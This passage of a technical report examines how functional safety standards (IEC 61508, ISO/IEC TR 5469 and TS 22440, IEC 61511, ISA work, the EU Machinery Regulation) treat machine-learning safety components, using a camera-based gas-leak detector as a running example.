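Assigning the class takes more work because the learned parameters rule out class I for the component as a whole, so the developer must determine whether other methods could support them. Class II is plausible because the hall is closed, the cameras are fixed, the model is frozen, and engineers can release gas under controlled conditions. If the developer found no way to show, for example, that the model handles a new kind of steam plume, the component would belong in class III and could not perform the safety function.

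In the other design, the model only alerts the control room, and the conventional two-out-of-three trip stays in service. The network and its class are unchanged, but the usage level depends on what the plant assumes in its risk calculation.

Level C fits if the plant takes no credit for the alert in its risk calculation. Suppose a leak reaches the fixed sensors once every five years, and early warnings let operators prevent 60% of these demands on the trip. The trip then has to act only once every 12.5 years. If the plant's calculation still uses one demand every five years, a failed model only returns the hall to the risk the plant had already accepted.

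The classification changes if the plant relies on the alert. Say the trip misses one leak in 50, while the risk assessment allows fewer than one in 100. The plant could argue that alerted operators will catch more than half of the leaks that the trip misses. The model and the operators would then provide part of the required risk reduction, which makes A2 the better classification. IEC accepts in its 2025 draft of Part 1 that a person can be part of a safety-related system, though it does not consider the human factors in detail. The plant would also need evidence that the model and the trip do not tend to miss the same leaks.

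Calling a system "advisory" is therefore not enough to lower its usage level. The advisory design does not qualify for level D either, because operators act on the alerts and so change the demand on the trip. Even at level C, a class II model needs an appropriate set of requirements, although these can be lighter when the safety case does not depend on the model.

### The three-stage realization principle

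ISO/IEC proposes a "three-stage realization principle", derived from ISO/IEC 22989, the standard for AI concepts and terms, for technology whose compliance with existing standards cannot be shown directly. The stages are data acquisition, the induction of knowledge from data and human expertise, and the processing that generates outputs.

For the leak detector, data acquisition includes placing the cameras, recording leaks and labelling the images. Knowledge induction includes choosing and training the network. It also uses human expertise, for example when an engineer decides which wavelengths of infrared light the cameras should record. In the processing stage, the installed detector turns new images into a decision.

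At each stage, developers select the relevant properties, choose methods that can demonstrate them, and derive acceptance criteria for the results. The criteria below are invented examples.

| Stage | Property | Possible acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | The data cover the conditions in the hall | At least 200 recorded leaks for each combination of day or night and steam or clear air |
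| Knowledge induction | The model rarely misses a leak | No misses in 748 independent test leaks |
| Processing and output | The installed model behaves like the tested one, and fast enough | The same decision on every test image, each within two seconds |

The figure of 748 is based on the 0.004 remaining in the detector's failure budget after accounting for the hardware. If the true miss rate were 0.004, the chance of seeing no misses in 748 independent leaks would be 0.996⁷⁴⁸, or just under 5%. Detecting all 748 would therefore support a miss rate below 0.004 with about 95% confidence, if the test leaks resemble those that will occur in the hall.

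This approach lets the assessor examine the model's development before the final test. If the model misses leaks in steam, the team can check whether the recordings contained too little steam, whether training failed to use them, or whether somebody changed the model while preparing it for the plant's computer. The approach partly replaces the V-model's chain from requirement to module to code.

Still, the stages depend on each other more than modules in a conventional program do. A set of images that is sufficient for one network may be too small for another, so the criterion for the data can't be fully settled before training. Meeting all the criteria also does not by itself establish a SIL. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it cannot require 200 recordings or 748 tests, and the developer and assessor have to agree on such numbers themselves.

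### The classes in the third edition of IEC 61508

IEC's 2025 drafts bring this scheme into the basic safety standard. The draft of Part 4 adds definitions for the software technology classes, with "artificial intelligence" in inverted commas beside them. The scope clauses do not define usage levels, so they adopt only one of the scheme's two axes.

The drafts of Parts 1 and 3 give the classes different treatment:

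| | Draft of Part 1 (general requirements) | Draft of Part 3 (software) |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | In scope | In scope |
| Class II | In scope, in combination with additional requirements from TS 22440 | In scope, without that condition |
| Class III | Only in a note about hardware | In scope |
| Role of TS 22440 | Source of additional requirements and further details | Source of further details |

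IEC explains in the note that the SIL concept can apply to hardware that runs algorithms of any class. A manufacturer could therefore offer a computer suitable for SIL 2 functions and run a class III model on it, but the hardware rating would not measure how well the model recognises a leak.

Neither Part 1 nor Part 3 supports a SIL claim for a class III model. Under Part 1, the model would have no route to compliance. Part 3 looks more permissive because it lists class III alongside class II without restriction, but this only makes the model subject to Part 3's requirements for specification and testing, which it would presumably fail. A supplier could still quote Part 3 in isolation and give a customer the impression that it supports a SIL claim.

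The mismatch may be an editing error. IEC's Part 1 draft cites definitions 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 for the three classes, while its Part 3 draft cites 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. The contents list of the Part 4 draft gives 3.2.17 to "direct verification", which means checking a software tool's output without relying on another tool, so the references in Part 1 appear to be one number too high.

Another inconsistency could matter more in a certification dispute. IEC makes class II in Part 1 depend on "additional requirements" from TS 22440, but omits that document from the normative references, the list of other documents whose content forms part of a standard's requirements. A certifier could reasonably cite the scope clause to require TS 22440 for a class II component, and the developer could cite the list to argue that IEC had not made it mandatory.

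Except in the definitions and scope, the drafts refer to other documents for AI. In the foreword to Part 3, IEC limits all requirements on AI, security and human factors to references to outside guidance.

Other new rules can still affect AI, particularly at the B levels. IEC lists new requirements for offline software tools in Annex H of the final draft of Part 3. The 2025 version of that annex covered how to classify a tool in its context of use, control its configuration and build confidence from its development or usage history. A team that used a language model to write shutdown logic would have to consider these rules. An engineer's direct check of the generated logic would provide much clearer evidence than a good record with an earlier version of the model.

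The catalogue entries for the final drafts show that voting closed in November 2026, but they give no result or publication date. An earlier entry from IEC's European process gave a publication date of 7 September 2026, which passed before voting closed. The only remaining estimate is The 61508 Association's forecast of early 2027.

The classes appear to remain in Part 1, because IEC's summary of the final draft still lists a clarification in the scope on "artificial intelligence", with "software technology class" in brackets. For Part 3, AI came first in the 2025 list of technical changes but is missing from the list for the final draft. IEC may have removed the scope item, or it may no longer consider it a significant change. The public summaries do not quote the final scope clauses, so they do not show whether the disagreement over class III remains.

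It is also unclear whether the new edition will keep "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", the old entry in Table A.2. IEC lists a revised annex on "proven in use" evidence among the changes to Part 7, which explains the techniques, but does not mention AI. In the 2025 draft of Part 3, IEC kept the original reference numbers and entered "Not Used" wherever it had deleted a technique. If the final edition does the same, row 5 will contain either the technique or "Not Used". Until publication, the 2010 entry and its NR grades apply.

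### ISO/IEC TS 22440: requirements, guidance and examples

The specification on which the Part 1 draft relies began as a proposal from IEC SC 65A, the subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508. BSI, the British national standards body, opened the proposal for comment and reproduces it in *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*. The proposal's justification was that existing horizontal standards, which many industries share, did not comprehensively address safety-critical AI, which made adoption difficult. Its scope covers the same three uses as TR 5469 and adds general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

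The requirements and guidance were originally to share one document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. On 6 May 2024, ISO/IEC ended that project and registered separate parts. According to BSI, the split did not change the overall scope.

| Part | Content | Known status |
|---|---|---|
| TS 22440-1 | Requirements | Registered in May 2024; still in draft in June 2026 |
| TS 22440-2 | Guidance | Registered in May 2024; no publication recorded |
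| TS 22440-3 | Examples of application | Committee draft; comment period closed in April 2026 |

Part 1 matters most because it sets requirements, and developers can conform only to requirements. ISO/IEC intends it for use with the applicable functional safety standards, so it would add to IEC 61508 without replacing it. The leak detector's valves, wiring and inference code would stay under the existing rules. Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects. For Part 3, the IEC entry lists 10 April 2026 as the end of the voting and comment period, and the ISO entry lists 11 April. A committee draft normally has to pass at least one more ballot before publication.

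Joint Working Group 4 (JWG 4) develops the series. It combines SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for AI, with IEC SC 65A. TR 5469 came from a working group of SC 42 alone, according to the cover of a late draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023). The joint group gives SC 65A, which maintains IEC 61508, a formal part in writing the AI requirements.

Reynolds & Moore (2026), a company that employs a voting member of JWG 4, announced a webinar on the draft for 30 June 2026. The webinar was to cover how four working concepts (SWTC, AUL, AISC and AIP) relate to each other, the future direction of Part 1, and changes since a similar event in 2025. SWTC matches IEC's "software technology class". The announcement does not expand the other three, although AUL would fit "AI Application and Usage Level", ISO/IEC's name for the second axis in TR 5469. The requirements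 were evidently still changing a few months before IEC closed its vote.

Reynolds & Moore expects TS 22440 to equip companies to "confidently deploy AI in safety-critical decision-making". That is optimistic for a draft, and the company warns that the content may change. Even if a specification sets out what evidence developers should collect, that evidence may not exist for a given model.

### A finished standard and an unfinished specification

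If the final text of IEC 61508 keeps the 2025 wording and appears in early 2027, it may refer developers of class II components to requirements that ISO/IEC has not yet published. To conform to Part 1, a developer must demonstrate that all the relevant requirements have been satisfied. IEC allows a safety case as one way of doing this, but a developer cannot demonstrate compliance with requirements that are still in preparation.

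IEC still has good reasons to keep the AI rules in a separate document. It took more than 16 years to replace the 2010 edition, and its drafts propose keeping the new text unchanged until 2028. Machine learning methods that look promising today could be obsolete well before a fourth edition. JWG 4 could revise a technical specification without reopening the rules for relays, valves and ordinary software.

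A shared document could also limit the number of competing AI rules. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, lists ISO 21448, ISO/TS 5083 and ISO PAS 8800 as three automotive documents on the subject. BSI records that the ISO PAS 8800 project drew on TR 5469. Machinery and process-industry committees could likewise take their classes and requirements from one source, which would help a manufacturer that sells the same machine-learning sensor to several industries.

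IEC already leaves cybersecurity countermeasures to ISA/IEC 62443 in the same way. That series has published requirements and certification schemes, but the counterpart IEC would rely on for class II components is not yet final.

The gap also gives suppliers an incentive to describe a small network as transparent enough for class I, because class I lets them use the existing rules immediately, while class II means waiting or negotiating. Two certifiers could disagree about whether such a network qualifies. The definitions alone may not resolve the dispute, because they depend on whether existing standards are sufficient, which is what the certifiers would be disagreeing about.

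Splitting the scheme between committees could also lead to inconsistent classifications. IEC defines the classes in Part 4 of IEC 61508, while JWG 4 works with them in TS 22440. If JWG 4 refines a boundary after IEC publishes, the same component could belong to class II in one document and class III in the other until IEC amends its standard. The discrepancy between the drafts of Parts 1 and 3 shows that inconsistencies can arise even within a single subcommittee.

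On balance, the detailed requirements are better placed in a separate specification, because committees do not yet have enough experience to write requirements that would stay unchanged in a basic standard for a decade or more. The order of publication is a problem, which IEC could have reduced by stating what developers should do with class II technology until TS 22440 is available, but the scope clauses of the 2025 drafts contain no such provision.

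In the meantime, a developer who wants the model itself to stop the compressor has to agree with the assessor on what evidence to provide, probably using TR 5469 as a framework. The resulting safety case might be sound, but another assessor could demand different evidence. A SIL rating for the detector's computer would not cover the model's learned parameters, so customers should also check exactly what any certificate covers.

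## What ISA and the process-industry committees have done

As of December 2026, ISA has published no standard or technical report on AI, so a plant owner negotiating the evidence for a learned detector has no ISA requirement to meet, and an assessor has none to check. It has issued a position paper, and its members, staff and guests have given their views in talks, blog posts and an online forum.

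### The 2025 position paper

ISA released *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation* on 6 November 2025. In the press release, ISA (2025) describes it as a concise overview for operations leaders, engineers, cybersecurity professionals, educators and policymakers.

The paper covers eight areas of concern, from human safety to the industry's dependence on a few large AI suppliers. On safety, ISA writes that AI systems "cannot be allowed to malfunction". This would be unusable as a requirement because no valve or model could meet it. Functional safety assumes that equipment will sometimes malfunction and limits how often. Even a SIL 2 function may fail on almost one demand in 100.

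In a more useful passage on transparency, ISA calls large machine learning models essentially black boxes, describes their testing as complex and incomplete, and finds "no well-established assurance regime and a lack of clear standards". ISA does not mention ISO/IEC TR 5469, which was already available, but the judgement still holds because TR 5469 contains no requirements and TS 22440 is unfinished.

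ISA then calls on industry, policymakers and universities to help develop comprehensive standards, and commits to leading the effort. It names no committee, deadline or first topic. ISA lists human safety first among its concerns, but it recommends its cybersecurity series, ISA/IEC 62443, as a starting point and leaves out the safety standards of its own ISA84 committee. Security measures could help stop an attacker from altering the leak detector's parameters, but they do not show that the original parameters can recognise a leak.

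### What the committees are working on

ISA's *Shaping the Future of Automation Standards* lists 21 standards committees, covering subjects from instrument air to building automation, but none for AI. The newest, ISA113, deals with connecting workflow systems from different vendors, and ISA (2026) sought members for it in March. None of the 20 projects that ISA announced between April 2023 and July 2025 is on AI, and the published scopes of ISA84 and ISA99 do not cover it.

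A working group could be discussing AI without appearing on any of these lists. However, *From the Editor* (Bassett, 2025) reports that when a member asked on ISA's forum about existing standards for AI in automation, Eric Cosman, who co-chairs ISA99, knew of none. Jonas Berge of the automation company Emerson knew of none either, and replied with questions that a standard might answer, such as how a plant can safely use a language model's output.

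ISA lists five standards and eight technical reports from ISA84. Two are relevant to the leak detector, although ISA's descriptions of them don't mention AI. ISA-TR84.00.07, from 2018, gives guidance on evaluating fire and gas detection, including its coverage. If the cameras cover only 90% of the places where gas might escape, the detector will miss about a tenth of leaks, however good its hardware and model are. Coverage is also harder to assess for a learned detector, because the model can fail to recognise a plume that is in the camera's clear view.

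The other document, ANSI/ISA-84.91.03 (2025), covers low-integrity protection layers, which are instrumented measures that reduce risk but are subject to less strict rules than a full safety instrumented system. It might suit the design in which the model only alerts operators. In the earlier example, the alert had to catch just over half of the leaks that the conventional trip misses. That is a risk reduction factor of about two, far below the factor of 10 where SIL 1 begins. The plant would still have to write requirements for the alert and test it, so the problem of specifying what a leak looks like would remain.

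ISA does enforce one rule about AI, to protect its copyright. A notice on its website prohibits users from entering ISA standards into AI tools such as ChatGPT and threatens to suspend the access of anyone who does. Yet the position paper lists using generative AI to mine standards and assess compliance as a benefit of the technology. An engineer who entered an ISA84 report into a chatbot to check a shutdown design against it would break the rule.

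Material under ISA's name can look more official than it is. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance (ISAGCA) runs a blog by staff and guest authors, and warns that guests speak only for themselves. In the blog post *ISA's New Position Paper Offers Stance on Industrial AI*, ISA's communications manager says the position paper's message includes building in controls for model drift and bias, but the paper mentions neither. The post is publicity, so a plant could not accurately cite it as ISA's position on drift.

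ISA also hosted an online session on AI at its SafeSec event on 9 October 2024. Three researchers based in Norway presented their own ideas, with slides titled *AI and Functional safety – Pain or gain or both?* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024).

| Item | Origin | Force |
|---|---|---|
| ISA84 and ISA99 standards | Committee consensus | Requirements, none specific to AI |
| ISA84 technical reports | Committee consensus | Guidance, none specific to AI |
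| Position paper, 2025 | ISA as an organisation | Opinion and a call for standards |
| Blog and forum posts | Staff, members and guests | Individual views or publicity |
| SafeSec session, 2024 | Three researchers | Individual proposals |

### The revision of IEC 61511

A rule on AI would have the most influence in IEC 61511, the process-sector standard, which ISA84 adopts for the United States. The 2016 edition is still current. The catalogue entry for IEC's *Corrigendum 1* (2016), which corrects Part 1, gives a stability date of 2028, meaning that IEC plans to leave the text unchanged until then.

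Work on the next edition is under way. According to Electrosuisse's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), an annual report from the Swiss national committee, the maintenance team had circulated several papers with proposed changes and planned a first committee draft for August 2026. No public record confirms that the draft appeared on time. Electrosuisse does not describe the changes, so it is unknown whether any concern AI.

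IEC has placed its AI work in other groups. *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026) charts them and is by the secretary of the parent committee, TC 65. The joint group writing TS 22440 has 64 experts. An ad hoc group on AI in industrial automation has 22, and another working group is preparing IEC 63718, a series on industrial software agents. Riccardo Mariani co-leads the joint group, leads the ad hoc group and co-leads the team that maintains Parts 1 and 2 of IEC 61508. His overlapping roles should help keep the AI rules consistent. The IEC 61511 team, with 94 experts, has a different leader, and the chart shows no AI group attached to it.

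National committees approved the 2025 drafts of all seven parts of IEC 61508, the basic standard, but Electrosuisse reports that the United States and the Netherlands voted against Part 1, and that both countries and Denmark voted against Part 4. Those two parts include the AI classes in their scope and definitions. They also cover much else, and Electrosuisse gives no reasons for the votes, so the votes don't show that these countries objected to the AI classes.

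### Who answers for a model trained on plant data

Manufacturers currently develop safety devices under IEC 61508, while plant owners and their contractors specify, integrate, operate and maintain the complete system under IEC 61511. IEC 61511 also covers the programming that plant engineers do when they configure a certified controller in a restricted language, for instance by connecting ready-made blocks for voting and timing. Anyone who writes safety software in a general-purpose language has to follow Part 3 of IEC 61508 instead.

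The owner's duties continue after start-up. *Functional Safety* (Wolters Kluwer, 2017) notes that duty holders must keep records of all incidents, process deviations and non-conformities. *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* (Control Global, 2018) says that changes to an existing safety system must meet IEC 61511. The boundary between IEC 61511 and IEC 61508 has caused confusion even without AI. In 2020 IEC published a technical report that explains how the two standards' terms differ and corrects common misreadings of IEC 61511.

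If a manufacturer trains the leak detector on its own recordings and sells it as a frozen model, the manufacturer and the plant divide responsibility much as they do for a gas sensor. The manufacturer is responsible for the model's parameters and states the conditions in which they are valid, such as the distance from the camera to the pipework. The plant has to check that its compressor hall meets those conditions.

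Training on the plant's own data makes it harder to separate the manufacturer's responsibility from the plant's. Suppose the manufacturer adapts the model with 300 recordings from the hall, all made by the plant during a maintenance shutdown, when there was no steam. A year later the detector misses a leak behind a steam plume. The plant chose the recordings, but the manufacturer accepted them and decided how to train on them, so each could reasonably blame the other.

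The plant might also retrain the model itself, using the manufacturer's software, and treat this as configuration, like setting an alarm limit. That would put the hardest part of the development under the lighter rules, although engineers don't choose a network's weights the way they choose an alarm limit. It makes more sense to treat a plant that retrains a safety model as the model's developer, which must meet the obligations of IEC 61508 for the new parameters. The manufacturer's certificate could still cover the inference code.

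Few plants could meet those obligations alone. In the earlier example, detecting all 748 test leaks supported a miss rate below 0.004, but only for the model parameters tested, so the tests must be repeated after retraining. A plant can't realistically release gas 748 times in a working compressor hall, and a manufacturer that owns a library of recorded leaks may not want to give it to customers. The manufacturer could test every retrained model against its library, while the plant adds a smaller number of releases on site.

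At the SafeSec session, Mary Ann Lundteigen, a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, asked what the scope for AI should be in IEC 61508 and in IEC 61511. She belongs to both the IEC 61511 maintenance team and an ISA84 working group. The slides give no answer. Until the committees settle the question, a contract can specify who selects the data, who labels them and who repeats the tests, but it cannot relieve the plant's operator of responsibility for running the plant safely.

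### AI in the IEC 61511 lifecycle

Lundteigen expected AI to be used in the near term mostly to assist engineers, especially with repetitive tasks that are slow because the information is scattered. An assistant could compare a new hazard analysis with earlier ones and point out conflicting assumptions. It could also turn the safety requirements into machine-readable data. During operation, it could help classify equipment failures, look for root causes and check whether a device was being used within the manufacturer's restrictions.

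Lundteigen expected AI to become part of a safety function only "in rare cases". The slides offer no figures to support this expectation, but the reasoning in the rest of the talk makes it plausible. A company that uses an AI assistant can have an engineer check the output, whereas putting the model in the safety function requires additional lifecycle phases. According to Lundteigen, existing functional safety standards do not cover these phases, although some methods from Parts 2 and 3 of IEC 61508 may help.

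For the leak detector, the phases could fit into the lifecycle as follows. The right-hand column is an invented example.

| IEC 61511 phase | Additional work proposed by Lundteigen | Leak detector |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation of safety functions | Decide whether to use AI, for which task and with how much autonomy | The model may stop the compressor without human approval |
| Hazard and risk assessment, repeated | Analyse the risks that AI introduces | Steam hides a plume; a needless stop disturbs equipment upstream |
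| Safety requirements specification | Specify the AI's task | Detect leaks above 0.1 kg per second within ten seconds, by day and night, with and without steam |
| Design and engineering | Prepare data; train and test the model; integrate it into a suitable architecture | Record leaks, freeze the model and test it on 748 further leaks |
| Operation and maintenance | Monitor inputs and outputs | Look for dirty lenses, new pipework and a rise in false alarms |
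| Modification | Decide whether to retrain, then return to training or an earlier phase | Collect new recordings after the plant adds a steam line |

The choice of autonomy level affects all the later work. Lundteigen borrows three levels from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in which AI assists people, collaborates with them or operates autonomously. A detector that stops the compressor by itself is at the third level. One that only alerts the control room is at the first, and the team may avoid much of the later work.

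Under IEC 61511, installation follows design, but the team cannot finish designing this model without recordings from cameras already in the hall. It would have to install the cameras early and collect data while the conventional trip continues to protect the compressor. If the recordings had to cover both summer and winter, this could add most of a year to the project. The team would also have to keep the cameras exactly where they were, or show that moving them made no difference.

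Monitoring is harder than the table's single line suggests. A conventional proof test can show that a valve still closes, but for the model the plant would want to know that the miss rate is still below 0.004, and a hall with one dangerous leak every five years will provide almost no evidence of that. Even with one test release a month, the plant would need 62 years to collect another 748 results. Monitoring can therefore detect changed inputs or more frequent false alarms long before it can show whether the model is missing more leaks. Niclas Flehmig, the third speaker, proposed an architecture with separate components for monitoring and updating the model, under human supervision.

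### Myklebust's argument for assurance cases

Thor Myklebust of the research institute SINTEF discussed how to persuade an assessor when the standards offer no suitable method. Myklebust, who works on IEC 61508, called the standard somewhat outdated and pointed out that TR 5469 is only informative. Myklebust proposed using an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, and compared it to arguing in court. Its main advantage, in Myklebust's view, is that it covers safety issues outside the scope of existing standards. The slides list 14 topics that such a case would have to address for AI, including data, training, acceptance criteria and "defeaters", which are doubts that would undermine the argument if they proved correct.

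For the leak detector, the central claim might be that the model misses fewer than 0.4% of dangerous leaks in this hall. The 748 successful tests support it. A possible defeater is that the engineers released all the gas from the same three points, so the tests were not independent and amount to far fewer than 748 pieces of evidence. The developer could test releases from other points or narrow the claim to leaks near the three it tested. A developer who only followed a checklist of prescribed techniques might never notice this weakness.

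A court hears from two sides, but the supplier usually writes the assurance case and has a commercial interest in its success, so someone else has to look for the defeaters. An assessor who knows little about machine learning could accept a well-written case for a poor model. Myklebust also has a stake in the method as a founder of the Agile Safety Case approach. Even so, an assurance case suits learned parameters better than the existing tables do, because the developer has to explain why each piece of evidence supports the claim.

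Myklebust also expected certification bodies to "require" technical reports and specifications on AI as well as full standards. A developer may therefore have to follow TR 5469 to get a certificate, although nobody can formally conform to it. Myklebust recommended agreeing on a profile, a selection of the relevant parts of each document.

### Slow standards and fast deployment

Cosman told the ISA forum that standards can take years because they recognise commonly accepted practices, which are changing quickly in AI. ISAGCA adds that companies should build on existing standards because these give IT and plant engineers a common language and avoid one-off approaches that are hard to maintain and secure. Belliardi also notes that IEC has invested heavily in its current projects and that manufacturers using AI must meet today's safety and security standards in any case.

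These are good reasons to keep the existing rules for the valves, wiring and inference code, but they are less convincing for the learned parameters. If committees wait for accepted practice before they write requirements, and assessors wait for requirements before they accept a model in a safety function, both will have little to base their decisions on. Advisory systems can partly solve this, since plants can use them now and compare their alerts with what the conventional trip detects. Real leaks are so rare, though, that many plants would have to pool their records.

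The delays can last years. IEC's subcommittee decided in October 2018 to issue a committee draft of the new IEC 61508 around March 2020 and finish about two years later, according to *IEC TR 63069*, a post on a system-safety mailing list. The draft came out around the beginning of October 2022 (Ladkin, 2022, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*). Publication is now likely in early 2027, about five years late. The volume of documents is part of the explanation. Electrosuisse says that the Swiss committee for TC 65 distributed 320 documents in 2025, including 154 for a vote, and that its experts can hardly study them all in depth.

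If IEC 61511 reached committee draft in August 2026 and kept to a two-year timetable, the new edition would appear in the summer of 2028. At the pace of IEC 61508, it would appear around the end of 2030. American plants would wait longer, since ISA84 did not adopt the 2016 edition until late 2017. *Functional safety* (Generowicz, 2016) traces the standard from ISA's 1996 original to the first IEC edition in 2003, and the second edition took another 13 years.

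Other organisations have responded to the gap. ASTM International (2026), an American standards body, set up a committee on AI in manufacturing in April because industrial AI was advancing faster than the standards needed to deploy it. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, is government guidance for infrastructure operators. It lists drifting process models and bypassed safety processes among the risks. Neither effort has produced requirements for a learned safety function. NIST, the US standards institute, has also published slides on ISO's work, which report that AI in manufacturing largely lacks performance and testing benchmarks.

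ISA84 could act sooner than IEC by issuing a technical report, as it did for the cybersecurity of safety systems. It published that report in 2017, was revising it in October 2021 and released the new version in 2024. Guidance on leak detectors that use machine learning would fit naturally in ISA-TR84.00.07, the report on fire and gas detection. ISA planned to discuss ideas for updating that report at a meeting in October 2021, but it was still selling the 2018 edition at the start of 2026.

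## Machinery and robots: standards, European law and certificates

The machinery committees took a position on machine learning several years before ISA did. ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery* (ISO/TR 22100-5, 2021) accompanies ISO 12100, the basic standard for assessing machine risks. The report explains how to include machine learning in a risk assessment if the learned application is designed to act within specific limits.

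Suppose a learned controller determines how a robot arm grips boxes of different shapes. A fence surrounds the arm, and a conventional safety function limits its speed. Assessors can then assume that the arm might make any movement inside the fence up to that speed, so they don't have to predict which movements the model will produce.

ISO excludes two kinds of application from the report: machine learning designed to act beyond specified limits, with unpredictable effects, and any safety system that uses AI, such as a safety-related sensor. A camera that uses machine learning to stop a robot arm when somebody walks in is therefore out of scope, even if its model no longer changes and it monitors a single doorway.

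This division was reasonable in 2021, when there was no ISO/IEC report on functional safety and AI. According to IBF Solutions, a company that sells software for machinery compliance, the draft of the next EN ISO 12100 incorporates ISO/TR 22100-5 and covers unintended self-developing behaviour under risk assessment. A full standard would then cover the subject, but it would still not explain how to prove that a camera system based on machine learning works.

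### Control systems and robots

Designers of machine controls mostly use IEC 62061 or ISO 13849. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), the current edition of IEC 62061, does not mention AI in its scope or its list of main changes. It excludes the design of complex programmable electronic subsystems. A machine builder could use IEC 62061 to connect a finished camera to the robot's stop circuit, but the manufacturer would have to develop the camera under another standard, normally IEC 61508.

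The main part of IEC 62061 covers functions in high-demand or continuous mode, which makes the statistical approach from the leak detector much harder to apply. A SIL 2 stop function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If one person enters the robot cell each hour, the model could miss no more than one entry in a million, even if it were allowed all of those failures. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million test entries without a miss, compared with 748 gas releases for the leak detector.

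The 2015 edition of ISO 13849 determines a performance level from the circuit's architecture, the mean time to a dangerous failure, the share of failures that diagnostics detect, and the resistance to faults that affect several channels at once. These factors describe how well the equipment withstands and reveals faults, so a camera with perfect electronics could score highly on all of them and still fail to recognise a crouching person.

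The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) interpret the standard as assuming that a robot becomes safe when it stops or loses power. This assumption works for an arm bolted to the floor, whose brakes hold it in place, but not for a robot that has to balance.

In April 2025, the sector rapporteur of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC knew of no machinery committee trying to address AI specifically, according to the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025).

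### The Machinery Regulation

European lawmakers acted before the standards committees. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Anyone who sells a machine in the EU must meet the regulation's essential health and safety requirements. A product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

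Under the regulation, a safety component can consist entirely of software. A safety component is one that serves a safety function, is placed on the market separately and would endanger people if it failed. The machine must also be able to run without it, or with an ordinary component in its place.

Part A of Annex I lists the products for which a notified body, an independent certifier authorised by an EU member state, must always take part in the assessment. Two of the six categories concern machine learning. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The other covers machines with such systems built in, although the notified body assesses only those systems.

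The manufacturer can choose from three procedures. In the first, type examination, the notified body examines the design of a product type, and the manufacturer then checks that its production matches. In the second, the notified body assesses the manufacturer's full quality system. In the third, it verifies a single machine. The third could suit a one-off production line, while a camera sold in thousands would normally go through type examination.

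Annex III sets the technical requirements. For control systems with self-evolving behaviour or logic that operate with varying levels of autonomy, these include:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- The system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for one year.

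Other provisions apply to control systems in general. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase. A log of new safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. Safety software must also be protected against deliberate corruption.

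These rules make online learning hard to justify in a safety function. The manufacturer of a person detector that updates its own parameters would have to show that no possible update could make it miss more people. Online learning is easier to justify in the gripping controller, because the fence and the speed limit stay the same whatever the controller learns.

The annex makes one general concession, for requirements that the state of the art makes impossible to meet. The manufacturer must then design the product to come as close to meeting them as possible. A supplier might cite this for a learned detector whose miss rate nobody can reduce further, but the argument would be weak where a conventional light curtain could do the same job.

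### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and most learned safety components are likely to be frozen.

On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems whose behaviour can change after sale. One argument for this reading is that the manufacturer has to consider hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, and a frozen model does not evolve. The words "self-evolving" would also be redundant if every component that uses machine learning qualified. The drafting history supports the narrow reading too, since an earlier version of the list covered all AI systems that ensure safety functions.

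On a broad reading, the term also covers models that evolved during training and then stopped. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, takes this view, arguing that the risk comes from how a model acquires its behaviour, whether or not it continues to learn. A pre-trained neural network that detects anomalies in factory equipment would then count, even though its parameters stay fixed. Intertek cites no specific provision or ruling, and it has a commercial interest because it sells AI assurance services.

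The regulation's criteria for Part A provide a better argument for the broad reading. A product with a serious inherent risk belongs in Part A if, for example, harmonised standards do not cover the relevant requirements or the methods for assessing the risk of a new technology are uncertain. Both are true of frozen models. The narrow reading would also leave the two machine learning categories almost empty, because online learning is hard to justify in a safety function.

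The narrow reading fits the wording better, while the broad one fits the reasons for having a Part A. A court could reasonably adopt either. The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, and its expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, but not the chapter on AI-based safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editorial group reported in October that it had not yet fully agreed on the draft. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

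For some products, the answer makes little practical difference. Part B of Annex I lists devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions, whether or not they use machine learning. Their manufacturers can assess conformity themselves only if they follow harmonised standards or Commission common specifications that are specific to the product category and cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body too.

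| Product with a frozen model | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that stops a robot when it detects a person | Notified body, unless specific standards cover all requirements | Notified body |
| Logic unit that decides when to stop a machine | Notified body, unless specific standards cover all requirements | Notified body |
| Gas-leak detector sold as a safety component for compressors | Manufacturer's own assessment | Notified body |
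| Gripping controller with no safety function | Depends on the machine, not the model | Depends on the machine, not the model |

At the April 2025 meeting, an industry representative asked whether Part B products would be exempt from third-party assessment if the standards were late. The European Commission replied that this would not be legally possible. A manufacturer of a learned person detector should therefore plan for assessment by a notified body under either reading.

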